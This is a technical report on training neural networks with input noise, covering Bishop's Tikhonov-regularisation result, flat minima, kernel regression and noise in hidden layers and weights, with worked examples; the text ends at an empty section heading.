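# Training on noisy inputs: does it lead neural networks to smoother functions and flatter minima?

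## Input noise, smooth functions and flat minima: the claim and its terms

Training with input noise is a way to make a neural network perform better on data outside its training set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them using examples paired with correct answers, called labels. With input noise, the trainer makes a small random change to each example before the network processes it, but keeps the label the same. The method dates from around 1990 and is still in use. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, trained image classifiers with noise in one of every five passes through the data, and accuracy rose on both clean and corrupted images. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) applies the same idea to a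 decoder that turns brain recordings into speech.

A common explanation for why input noise helps is that it makes the learned function less sensitive to its input. According to this explanation, a less sensitive function sits in a flatter region of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and networks in flat regions do well on new data. The explanation is hard to judge mainly because it infers low sensitivity to the weights from low sensitivity to the input.

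### The procedure

Let f(x; w) stand for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and let ℓ measure the error of that output against the label y. One training step then goes like this:

1. Pick a training example (x, y) at random.
2. Draw a random vector ξ with one entry for each coordinate of x. Each entry has mean zero and variance σ², and the usual choice is a Gaussian.
3. Compute the error on the disturbed input with the old label, ℓ(f(x + ξ; w), y).
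4. Move the weights a small step downhill, w ← w − η∇ℓ(f(x + ξ; w), y), where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights and η is the learning rate.

Without the random vector, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the training loss L(w), the average of ℓ over all the clean training examples. SGD is stochastic because each step estimates the slope of L from one example or a small batch. Input noise adds a second source of randomness. Each time an example is used, it gets a new random vector, as in the procedure that Bishop (1995) analysed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Corrupting the data set once and reusing the corrupted copy is a different procedure.

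The fresh draw matters because large networks can often interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly and the training loss falls to zero. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, explain that noise helps by blurring the data. The network never receives the same input twice, so it cannot simply memorise the training set. Bishop similarly describes the noise as smearing out each data point, which makes it hard to fit precisely. This intuition does not involve the weights. If the noise is Gaussian, the noisy copies of any two examples overlap, so when their labels differ, no single function can fit all the copies of both, and the average error on noisy data stays above zero.

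### The function's surface and the loss surface

A simple case is the straight-line model f(x) = v + ux, whose two weights are the offset v and the slope u. The training set has three examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1, and each label equals its input. The best line has slope 1 and passes through all three points.

One drawing of this model puts the input along the bottom and the output as the height. It shows the function, and the steepness of the function is the slope u. For a network with many inputs and outputs, the corresponding object is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Small entries mean that a small change in the input barely moves the output, and this is the main sense in which people call such a function smooth. (Some also ask for small second derivatives with respect to the input, so that the surface bends little.)

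A second drawing plots the training loss as height above a plane whose axes are the two weights, u and v. The entire line from the first drawing is a single point on this plane. The loss forms a bowl with its lowest point at u = 1 and v = 0. The loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, describes how strongly the bowl curves. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move, and a flat minimum is a setting of the weights where both the loss and the sharpness are low.

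Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, and the measures can disagree. If the training loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian of this bowl has eigenvalues 2/3 and 1. One measure is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 5/3 here. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the trace and call it "flatness", although a larger trace means a sharper minimum. A second measure is the largest eigenvalue, here 1, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives as a common choice. A third is the greatest rise in the loss within a given radius of the minimum, which is 0.005 for a radius of 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to keep this rise small by lowering the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights.

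If the labels are changed to −5, 0 and 5, the best line has slope 5 and is five times as sensitive to its input as before. The bottom of the loss bowl moves to u = 5, but the bowl keeps the same shape, so all three measures of sharpness are unchanged. For a straight line, the Hessian depends only on the training inputs, not on the line's slope. A deep network's Hessian does change with its weights, so the function and loss surfaces could be connected there, but showing this takes an argument beyond using the word "smooth".

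### Where the two ideas came from

According to Bishop, early experiments by Sietsma and Dow in 1991 showed that training with noisy inputs can improve a network's results on new data. *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise* (Koistinen and Holmström, 1991) connected the method to kernel estimation, a family of statistical techniques that smooth a data set by spreading each point over its surroundings. In 1995, Bishop showed that small input noise acts on average like a penalty on the squared derivatives of the network's function with respect to its inputs. His companion report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995), compared noise with three other ways of limiting a network's complexity: choosing a smaller architecture, adding a penalty to the loss, and stopping training early. He recommended adding a penalty for most applications,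 partly because noise takes more computation when the training method processes the whole data set at once and so needs many noisy copies of it.

The idea of flat minima has a different origin, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994). The paper proposed an algorithm that looks for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gives a fuller account and justifies the search by description length. Many of the weights in a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than in a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to write down, and minimum description length theory associates short descriptions with good performance on new data.

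Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm adds a term to the loss, built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and adds no noise to the inputs during training. In one test they trained ten networks with the term and ten without it on 200 points, some of them mislabelled. The networks trained without the term ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above the lowest achievable error rate, and those trained with it ended between 0 and 0.25 points above. The result is encouraging, but the task was tiny, and the term also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so flatness may not explain all of the improvement.

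Early theorists distinguished input space from weight space. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* derives the objectives that different kinds of noise produce and finds that input noise encourages an output that is smooth in the inputs, while weight noise encourages one that is smooth in the weights. Later writing is often less careful about the distinction. Wiemann and colleagues derive a penalty for impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully on or off, and conclude that it ideally leads to "flatter, more generalizable solutions", citing Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. They then point out that they reduce sharpness with respect to the inputs, not the weights. This caveat is correct, and it removes much of the support that the citation seemed to give.

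### Why "implicit regularisation" is ambiguous here

Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Textbooks divide it into explicit and implicit kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes them by mechanism. Explicit regularisation changes the objective by adding a penalty term, whereas implicit regularisation changes the path through weight space through step sizes, initialisation and stopping time. Input noise has features of both. The trainer adds it deliberately without writing a penalty into the loss, but averaging the loss over the noise produces one, and the individual random draws also perturb the path.

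Authors have resolved the ambiguity in incompatible ways. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) groups data augmentation (altering the training examples to get more varied ones) with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), as regularisers that an experimenter can switch on and off. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, object to that grouping and reserve "explicit" for techniques designed solely to restrict a network's effective capacity. By their definition augmentation is implicit, and so is input noise, which they describe as the simplest form of augmentation.

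The clash is clearest for dropout, a related method that sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero during training. Averaging over the random choices leaves an extra term in the loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, call this term the explicit effect and use "implicit" for the effect of the remaining randomness. They note in a footnote that earlier work used "implicit bias" for the same term they call explicit. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, also derive such an averaged term, but call it implicit. The sentence "the implicit regularisation of noise leads to flat minima" could therefore refer to the effect of either the averaged term or the remaining randomness.

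To avoid the problem, this report uses two plainer terms, the averaged effect and the residual effect. Let Δ be the loss with noise minus the loss without it. The averaged effect is how the mean of Δ over the noise changes the training objective. The residual effect is how the remaining randomness, Δ minus that mean, affects the path of training. The split follows the definitions in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) and *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Wang and colleagues, 2021), both of which add noise to the input and to the hidden layers.

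The straight line shows both parts. When it fits an example exactly, noise ξ on the input produces an error of ½u²ξ². The mean of this error is ½σ²u², a penalty on the slope that pulls u towards zero at every step. The remainder, ½u²(ξ² − σ²), changes sign from draw to draw and averages to zero. It doesn't push the weights in a consistent direction, but it still perturbs them, even when the fit is perfect.

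Experiments can also separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues did this for dropout by averaging the loss over k independent dropout draws before each step. This leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the covariance of the gradient noise from dropout by k, so any change in the trained network must come from the residual effect. They held the batch size fixed to keep a third factor, the randomness of the mini-batches, out of the comparison.

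### The account as four links

With these terms the common explanation becomes a chain of four claims:

1. Input noise, through its averaged effect, penalises sensitivity to the input.
2. Low sensitivity to the input means that the weights lie in a flat minimum.
3. The residual effect also pushes training towards flat regions.
4. Flatness is the reason the network does better on new data.

Yoo and Yoon (2025) give the most complete recent version of the argument in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, which covers augmentation in general and test data that differ systematically from the training data. They argue that every small change to the weights has the same effect on the output as some change to the input, and they bound the size of that input change using the network's derivatives. If the loss is low all around each training input, it must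 therefore also be low all around the weights. From this they derive a flatter minimum, which in turn gives a tighter bound on the error on new data. These steps cover the second and fourth links. Their flatness theorem, however, compares a solution with zero loss on the augmented data to one with zero loss on the original data. With Gaussian input noise, zero loss on the noisy data is impossible if any two training examples have different labels, so the theorem does not strictly apply to training with such noise.

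Ma and Ying connect the same two surfaces in the opposite direction, starting from a flat minimum and deriving a limit on the function's sensitivity to its inputs. Their proof that flat minima give smooth functions does not establish the converse, which the second link needs.

Support for the third link comes mostly from work on ordinary SGD. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (2022) describes it as a common finding, in theory and in experiments, that SGD's randomness tends to guide training towards flat minima. This applies to input noise only by analogy, and the leftover randomness of input noise may not have the same structure as mini-batch randomness. Camuto and colleagues found that the residual effect of Gaussian noise made their networks worse.

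The fourth link has to explain the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Flatness often goes along with a small gap, but *Flatness After All?* (2025) and *Conjugate Learning Theory* repeat the objection that sharp minima can generalise just as well. The links can also fail separately. Even if the second and third are false, input noise may still help, because a function that reacts less to small changes in its input could do better on new data however flat or sharp the loss is around its weights.

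## How averaging over input noise penalises input sensitivity

The first link, from input noise to a penalty on sensitivity, is algebraic. It is exact for a linear model but approximate for a neural network. Bishop worked out the approximation in 1995, and its conditions can easily fail when a large network trains on few examples.

### Linear regression, where the result is exact

Take a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per input coordinate and an offset b. Write r = f(x) − y for its error on a clean example, known as the residual. Adding noise ξ to the input changes the output by w·ξ, so the squared error becomes

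(r + w·ξ)² = r² + 2r(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)².

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because the noise has mean zero. The last term averages to σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, because the noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated. Input noise therefore adds exactly σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error. This holds for noise of any size, whatever the shape of its distribution.

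Least squares with this penalty is ridge regression, and in neural networks the same penalty is called weight decay. Shrinking the weights is the same as lowering the sensitivity to the input in a linear model, where the weights are the input Jacobian, but not in a deep network.

*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) instead describes the effect as a change in the data, with noise adding σ² to the variance of the inputs in every direction. If the clean inputs have variance s along a principal direction, the noise multiplies the least-squares coefficient for that direction by s/(s + σ²). With σ = 0.5, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80% of its coefficient, while one with variance 0.01 keeps about 4%. Noise therefore mainly reduces the model's use of directions in which the data barely vary. In the three-point example, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have variance 2/3, so the same noise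 lowers the best slope from 1 to about 0.73.

### Bishop's expansion for networks

A network's output is not linear in its input, so the change that ξ causes has no such simple form. Bishop assumed that the noise is small and replaced the network near each training input by a Taylor series. For a network with one output, let g be the gradient of f with respect to the input, which is the only row of the input Jacobian. Let ∇²f be the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of f along each input coordinate. The calculation has three steps:

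1. Expand the output: f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + g·ξ + ½ξᵀHξ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input.
2. Put this into the loss ½(f(x + ξ) − y)² and keep everything up to second order in ξ. The result is ½r² + r(g·ξ) + ½(g·ξ)² + ½r(ξᵀHξ).
3. Average over the noise. The term with a single ξ vanishes, (g·ξ)² averages to σ²‖g‖², and ξᵀHξ averages to σ²∇²f.

The averaged loss on one example is then approximately

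½r² + ½σ²‖g‖² + ½σ² r∇²f.

Bishop credits Webb with an earlier derivation of this two-term form. Bishop's printed formula gives the last term half the weight shown here, but expanding the square directly gives equal weights, as Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) also found in *Adding noise to the input of a model*. For example, when f(x) = x² and the label is 0, the order-σ² part of the exact average is 3x²σ², which only equal weights reproduce. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the last term drops out.

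The first added term, ½σ²‖g‖², fits the common explanation that noise penalises sensitivity. It is never negative, and it grows with the squared slope of the function and with the noise variance. The second, the curvature term, multiplies the residual by the Laplacian and can have either sign, so if it stayed, the common explanation would be at best partly correct.

### Why the curvature term drops out

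Bishop's argument applies to very large data sets, in which the same input can appear with different labels. Without noise, squared error is lowest when f(x) equals the average label at x. Small noise shifts the best function from that average by only order σ², so its residual, averaged over the labels at x, is also of order σ². The curvature term multiplies this residual by σ², which makes the term of order σ⁴, while the slope term remains of order σ².

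The curvature term can vanish even when the individual residuals are not small. Suppose that 70% of the labels at some input are +1 and 30% are −1. A network that outputs their average, 0.4, has residuals of −0.6 and 1.4. Weighted by how often they occur, these residuals sum to zero, so the curvature term is also zero.

Most real training sets have a single label for each input, and then there is nothing to average over. The network must then interpolate, at least approximately. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) uses this version, setting the curvature term to zero because f(x) ≈ y at every training point. By either route, the network that minimises the noisy loss also minimises, to order σ²,

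L(w) + (σ²/2n) Σ‖g(xᵢ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. With several outputs, ‖g‖² becomes the sum of all the squared entries of the input Jacobian. This is a Tikhonov penalty, a term added to the loss that grows with the squared derivatives of the learned function. Nothing in the proof is specific to neural networks. Their role is to be flexible enough to come close to the average label, since a model that is too rigid leaves systematic residuals, and with them the curvature term. (A linear model is exempt because it has no curvature.)

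The theorem describes where training ends. Early in training, the residuals are large and the curvature term can be as big as the slope term, so training with noise may follow a different path from training with the slope penalty. Bishop points out that the two penalties are different functions, though they lead to the same minimum. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* derives a version of the penalty for noise shaped like recorded artefacts, and says that the approximation becomes more precise as the model converges.

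Bishop proposed two ways of getting the same result without noise. One is to minimise the penalised loss directly. The other is to train normally and then correct the weights by

Δw = −σ² H_L⁻¹ ∇R,

where H_L is the loss Hessian at the original minimum, R is half the mean squared slope and ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights. On the three-point line with σ = 0.1, the formula lowers the slope by 0.0150, and the exact answer is 0.0148. With σ = 0.5 it gives 0.375 against an exact 0.273, so "small" already excludes a noise level that looks moderate. The formula also needs a loss Hessian with an inverse. A network with more weights than it needs to interpolate can change some combinations of them at no cost in loss, and its Hessian then has no inverse. The penalty can still select among the interpolating solutions in that case, but this formula can't say which one.

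### The cross-entropy version

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Let p be the network's probability that the label is 1 rather than 0. Bishop repeated the expansion for this loss and found more terms of uncertain sign, all of them multiplied by the residual p − y. Averaging over the labels removes them in the same way and leaves

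½σ² ‖∇p‖² / (p(1 − p)),

where ∇p is the gradient of p with respect to the input. (Bishop writes the output as y, so the weighting appears in his paper as 1/(y(1 − y)).) The weight on the squared slope is 4 when p = 0.5 and about 101 when p = 0.99.

With the usual output unit, this penalty is weak for confident predictions, although it looks heavy when written in terms of p. A network typically computes a score a and turns it into a probability by p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of a. In terms of the score, the penalty is ½σ² p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Under the approximation, a classifier that is confident about its training examples can therefore have a very steep score and incur almost no penalty.

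The approximation is misleading for classifiers trained to high confidence. Suppose the score is a = 20x, a training example at x = 1 has label 1, and σ = 0.5. The formula gives a penalty of about 0.0000001. But roughly 2% of the noisy copies land below zero, where the classifier is confidently wrong, and these alone raise the average loss above 0.08. The Taylor series misses them because it uses only the derivatives at x = 1. The noise must therefore be smaller than the formula suggests for the approximation to hold, and otherwise it can raise the loss far more than the formula predicts.

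### What the critics of the 1990s changed

Bishop's paper appeared during a dispute over Matsuoka's (1992) formal argument that injecting noise into the inputs is equivalent to reducing the network's sensitivity. *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994) identified a wrong assumption in the formula for sensitivity, and Matsuoka accepted the correction in the reply printed with it. *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (Grandvalet and Canu, 1995) corrected both Matsuoka's calculation and the conclusions drawn from it. Bishop attributes the problem to an inconsistent Taylor expansion that mishandled the second-order terms.

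The curvature term is easy to overlook, because if the expansion of f stops at g·ξ, squaring the error gives only the slope penalty. But the two terms are of the same order in σ, so dropping the curvature term needs a justification, which Bishop supplied. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, use the shorter derivation in their main text and put the curvature term in an appendix.

An's 1996 paper, *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, was more reserved about the equivalence. It describes the penalty terms from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularisation. They do differ away from the minimum, because ordinary regularisation has no term that depends on the residual. An also found that weak noise on the network's output only adds a constant to the objective, so it can't improve generalisation.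 With squared error, that constant is the variance of the output noise, which doesn't depend on the weights. Input noise has a different effect because the function's slope determines how much the noise changes the output.

A further worry was that the curvature term has no lower bound. Bishop warned that the two-term formula is unsuitable as a training objective for this reason, and Rifai and colleagues were concerned that a network that consistently overshoots or undershoots could lower its loss by bending more and more sharply. An exact identity helps to show how far the worry goes. Let f̄(x) be the network's output averaged over the noisy copies of x. Then, for noise of any size,

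average of ½(f(x + ξ) − y)² = ½(f̄(x) − y)² + ½ Var f(x + ξ),

where Var is the variance over the noise. Both parts are squares or averages of squares, so the true noisy loss can't fall below zero. Only the truncated series can. For small noise the variance is about σ²‖g‖², which gives the slope penalty, and f̄ differs from f by about ½σ²∇²f, which gives the curvature term. Reed and Marks read the Laplacian in the same way, as a measure of how far the function's average around a point differs from its value at the point. The curvature term therefore pulls the local average towards the label. A network that overshoots at x can bend downwards around x to compensate, and while this is a real effect of the noise, it isn't a reduction in sensitivity.

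Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, used the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads over time, to study when the Taylor series can be trusted. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise is equivalent to treating the loss at each input as a temperature and letting it diffuse for a time σ²/2. Bishop's result corresponds to the first instant of diffusion. Grandvalet and colleagues found that the quality of this approximation depends on the global smoothness of the network, because how long a first-instant estimate stays accurate depends on the whole temperature pattern, including parts far from the point of interest.

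Noise counts as small only if σ is small compared with the distance over which the function bends. Training determines that distance, so the small-noise condition depends partly on the outcome that the theorem is supposed to predict.

Reed and Marks note that noise penalises the gradient at the training points, whereas regularisation usually tries to keep it small for all inputs. Noise still helped in their example, in which they deliberately overtrained a network with 671 weights on 31 two-dimensional points. Without noise, the network learned a very convoluted boundary between the classes. Training again from the same starting weights and for the same time, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, gave a much smoother boundary. However, a zero gradient at a training point guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves away from it. Rifai and colleagues give the extreme example of a narrow spike,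 where the slope is zero at the very tip although the function is enormously steep right beside it.

The approximation did well on real data in their experiments. They trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with noise of standard deviation about 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The test error was 1.82% without regularisation, 1.33% with input noise and 1.31% with a direct penalty on the input Jacobian. On USPS, a second digit collection, noise and the penalty both gave 4.85%, compared with 5.74% without regularisation. Equal error rates don't prove that the learned functions were the same. Combining the two methods lowered the error further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS, so each seems to add something the other lacks at the settings used. Grandvalet and colleagues had suggested such a combination in 1997 on theoretical grounds.

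### Noise of any size

For squared error it is possible to do without the Taylor series and ask which function, out of all possible functions, has the lowest average loss on the noisy data. Suppose the network receives a noisy input z. It could have come from any of the training inputs, more probably from a near one than a far one. The labels of those training inputs compete for the output at z, and the value that minimises the average squared error is their weighted mean:

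f(z) = Σ yᵢ k(z − xᵢ) / Σ k(z − xᵢ),

where k is the probability density of the noise. Statisticians know this as the Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression estimator, and Koistinen and Holmström showed in 1991 that training with input noise aims at it. The formula is exact for any σ. It also gives the noisy problem a target at every input, as Reed and Marks emphasise, whereas ordinary training constrains the function only at the training points.

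Two training examples are enough to show how this differs from the simple picture of smoothing. Put label −1 at x = −1 and label +1 at x = +1, and use Gaussian noise. The weighted mean simplifies to

f(x) = tanh(x/σ²),

an S-shaped curve through zero. Its slope is largest midway between the examples, where it equals 1/σ². For comparison, the straight line through both points has slope 1 everywhere.

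| Noise σ | Output at x = 1 (label is 1) | Slope at the data | Slope midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With σ = 0.5, the function is almost perfectly flat at both examples, as one would expect from Bishop's theorem. Between them, its slope reaches four times that of the straight line. Its squared slope, averaged evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, is about 2.7, against 1 for the line. Reducing σ further makes the curve approach a sudden jump at zero. Increasing σ lowers the slope in the middle, but the slope at the data first rises, from 0.005 to 0.42, and by σ = 2 the function fits the labels poorly.

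Training on noisy inputs favours the steep function because its average loss under noise is lower. With σ = 0.5, the straight line has an average loss of 0.125, because noise anywhere along it changes the output. The tanh curve has an average loss of only about 0.034, because it makes its whole transition in the middle, where few noisy copies land, and stays flat where most of them do. Evaluated at the data, Bishop's formula gives the tanh curve a loss below 0.00001. This estimate is thousands of times too small because nearly all of the actual loss comes from the rare copies that cross the middle.

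None of this contradicts the theorem, because Bishop assumed plentiful data, so that the average label is defined throughout the input region and the best function approaches it as σ shrinks. With two isolated examples, the gap between them has no average label for the function to approach. The transition there is about σ² wide, which is narrower than the noise once σ is below 1, and the series fails for the reason Grandvalet and colleagues identified.

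With dense data, the effect of noise is closer to what people usually mean by smoothing. Reed, Marks and Oh analysed this case in a 1992 conference paper, *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. If the training data cover the whole input space, the network effectively learns the convolution of the true target with the noise density, which replaces each target value with an average of the values around it. A sharp step becomes a gradual S-curve. Reed and Marks add that, for this to be accurate, the inputs must be spread uniformly and the noise must be small compared with the size of the region, so that the region's edges don't matter. Convolution with a probability density cannot make a function's steepest slope steeper, so the steepening in the two-point example comes from the gap in the data.

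The functions that a real network can represent, and that training can find, determine which picture fits it. A straight line trained on the same two examples with σ = 0.5 can't become a tanh curve, and its slope drops from 1 to 0.8 instead. Koistinen and Holmström compared small networks with the kernel average itself. In one task, a network with 44 weights had to separate two overlapping classes in four dimensions, given 44 training examples and ten noisy copies of each. Its mean error rate was 28.1% without noise and 18.9% with it, compared with 20.1% for the kernel average and 11.6% for the best possible classifier. With 88 and 176 examples, the network trained with noise was again slightly more accurate than the kernel average. In a second task, fitting a sine curve, they added noise to the labels as well as the inputs. There the kernel average was clearly more accurate than the network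 trained with noise, which was more accurate than the one trained without it. The network's limits therefore also affect the result, and sometimes improve it.

Reed and colleagues calculated the averaged output f̄ exactly for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Each hidden unit applies the cumulative Gaussian curve, which closely resembles the usual sigmoid. Averaging such a unit over Gaussian input noise gives the same curve with its incoming weight vector w and its threshold divided by √(1 + σ²‖w‖²). This hardly changes small weight vectors but shrinks all large ones to a length of about 1/σ, so they compare the effect to weight decay. They checked the formula on a network with two inputs and three hidden units. Averaging 2,000 noisy samples at each grid point took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time, while rescaling the weights took a few seconds and gave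 nearly the same surface.

However, the rescaling reproduces only part of training with noise. In the exact identity above, it supplies f̄ but leaves out the variance of the output, which is the term that penalises sensitivity. A network trained on the rescaled output would have to match each label on average over the noise, with no extra penalty for fluctuating around it. The formula is also no longer exact for networks with more layers or a nonlinear output.

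### Many noise draws and few

These results all average over infinitely many noise draws, but real training uses a finite number. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) worked out how the number of draws affects a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. The model's output is nonlinear in the input but linear in the trained weights, which makes it simple enough to derive exact formulas for the training and test error as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features grow.

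They found that, with many Gaussian draws per example, noise injection is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a different activation function in the hidden units and a weighted ridge penalty in the loss, which shrinks some combinations of the output weights more than others. Both changes follow from the exact identity. Averaging each hidden unit over the noise gives the new activation. The variance of the output gives the penalty, which is a quadratic function of the output weights whose coefficients are the variances and covariances of the hidden units under the noise. The more a combination of hidden units varies under input noise, the larger its penalty. Noise therefore still penalises sensitivity in a nonlinear model, without any small-noise expansion, though the penalty acts on a network whose activation has also changed.

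The analysis assumes that the noisy copies are made once and then fitted together, rather than drawn anew at every step. Models of this kind often show a peak in test error when the number of features k equals the number of training examples n, because at that size the model can only just interpolate and needs extreme weights to do it. Dhifallah and Lu found that with m noisy copies per example the peak moves from k/n = 1 to k/n = m. This makes sense, since the model now needs about mn features to fit mn distinct points. With few copies, a model can more easily have more features than that, in which case it can fit every noisy copy exactly and the noise no longer prevents interpolation.

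Adding a few noisy copies can therefore make the model worse. A model with five times as many features as examples is well past its error peak when it trains on clean data, but five noisy copies of each example put it at the peak. With many more copies, the peak moves beyond the model's size and the many-draw equivalence applies. Part of the argument depends on a conjecture that, in large models, replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances doesn't change the errors.

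Deep networks lack such precise formulas. Grandvalet and colleagues proved bounds on how far the randomly perturbed loss can deviate from its average, but only for networks that are smooth everywhere. Rifai and colleagues noted that the penalty formula is valid only as the number of corrupted inputs tends to infinity, and left open how large the discrepancy is for a finite number. Even with fresh noise on each pass, 100 passes through the data provide only 100 noisy versions of each example, one at a time, and each weight update uses the current noise draw rather than the average over noise.

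## How noise in hidden layers or weights differs from noise in inputs

Bishop's expansion also works for noise added elsewhere in the network. Let q stand for whatever receives the noise: the input, the activations of a hidden layer (the numbers it passes on), or the weights. If each coordinate of q gets independent noise of small variance σ², the averaged loss on one example is approximately

ℓ + ½σ² tr(∇²_q ℓ),

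where ∇²_q ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to q, and tr is its trace. For squared error and a network with one output, the chain rule splits the trace into two parts:

tr(∇²_q ℓ) = ‖∇_q f‖² + r tr(∇²_q f),

where r is the residual. When q is the input, these are Bishop's slope term and curvature term. Wiemann and colleagues leave the trace whole and describe Gaussian input noise as a curvature penalty with no Jacobian term. The two descriptions agree, because the curvature of the loss already contains the squared slope of the function.

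The location of the noise determines which slope appears in the penalty. For example, the network f(x) = b·a·x has two weights and the hidden activation ax. When it is trained on the three earlier points, where each label equals its input, every setting with ab = 1 fits the data exactly and gives the same line. The penalties are ½σ²(ab)² for input noise, ½σ²b² for noise on the hidden activation, and ⅓σ²(a² + b²) for weight noise.

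| Weights | Input noise | Hidden-layer noise | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.5σ² | 0.67σ² |
| a = 4, b = ¼ | 0.5σ² | 0.03σ² | 5.35σ² |
| a = ¼, b = 4 | 0.5σ² | 8σ² | 5.35σ² |

The input-noise penalty depends only on the function, so it is the same in every row. The penalty from noise on the hidden activation is lower when a is large and b is small, because noise of a fixed size is then small relative to the hidden signal. The penalty from weight noise is lowest when the weights are equal.

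### Noise in every layer

Camuto and colleagues worked out the averaged effect of adding Gaussian noise to the input and to every hidden layer at once. Let J_k be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, where layer 0 is the input, so that J₀ is the input Jacobian. Let S be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Their Theorem 1 gives the average change in the loss on an example, for a network of L layers with noise variance σ_k² at layer k, as

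½ Σ σ_k² tr(J_kᵀ S J_k) + remainder,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to L − 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Follow the noise forward. The noise at each layer is the fresh draw plus whatever the earlier noise has become on its way there, written as a Taylor series.
2. Expand the loss in the noise that reaches the output, and average. Odd powers of each draw vanish because Gaussian noise is symmetric.
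3. Keep the second-order term for each layer, and within it only the part built from first derivatives of the network. Everything else goes into the remainder.

The remainder is everything the main term leaves out, so the theorem is more useful when the remainder is small. The remainder includes the higher-order terms and the interactions between noise in different layers. It also includes a more general form of Bishop's curvature term, the slope of the loss multiplied by second derivatives of the network, which is again of the same order in σ as the main term.

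With squared error, S is the identity matrix and the main term becomes ½ Σ σ_k²‖J_k‖², a weighted sum of the squared entries of every Jacobian. Its k = 0 term is Bishop's penalty. With cross-entropy, S has entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. S doesn't depend on the labels, and the main term can't be negative.

Camuto and colleagues then simplify the cross-entropy form by keeping only the diagonal of S, which gives each output's squared slope the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). They justify this with examples from small trained networks in which the diagonal terms dominate. The dominance is less clear at the input layer, so the simplification is least well supported for input noise. When there are only two classes and their scores have exactly opposite slopes, the simplified form gives half the correct value.

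They compared the remainder with the main term in six-layer networks of 256 units per layer, using small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and house prices. They used noise variances from 0.1 to 4 and 250 random initialisations, and estimated the remainder from 1,000 noise draws. The main term was larger every time, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps in ten networks. The test is lenient, because a remainder nearly as large as the main term would pass. It also covers only the start of training, when wide networks behave almost linearly.

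In a second test, which covers more of training, Camuto and colleagues trained some networks on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) with noise of variance 0.1, and others without noise but with the main term as an explicit penalty. Both groups had nearly the same test loss throughout, and it differed clearly from the test loss of networks trained with neither. At this noise level, the main term therefore seems to account for most of the noise's effect on test loss.

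### High frequencies and the layers near the output

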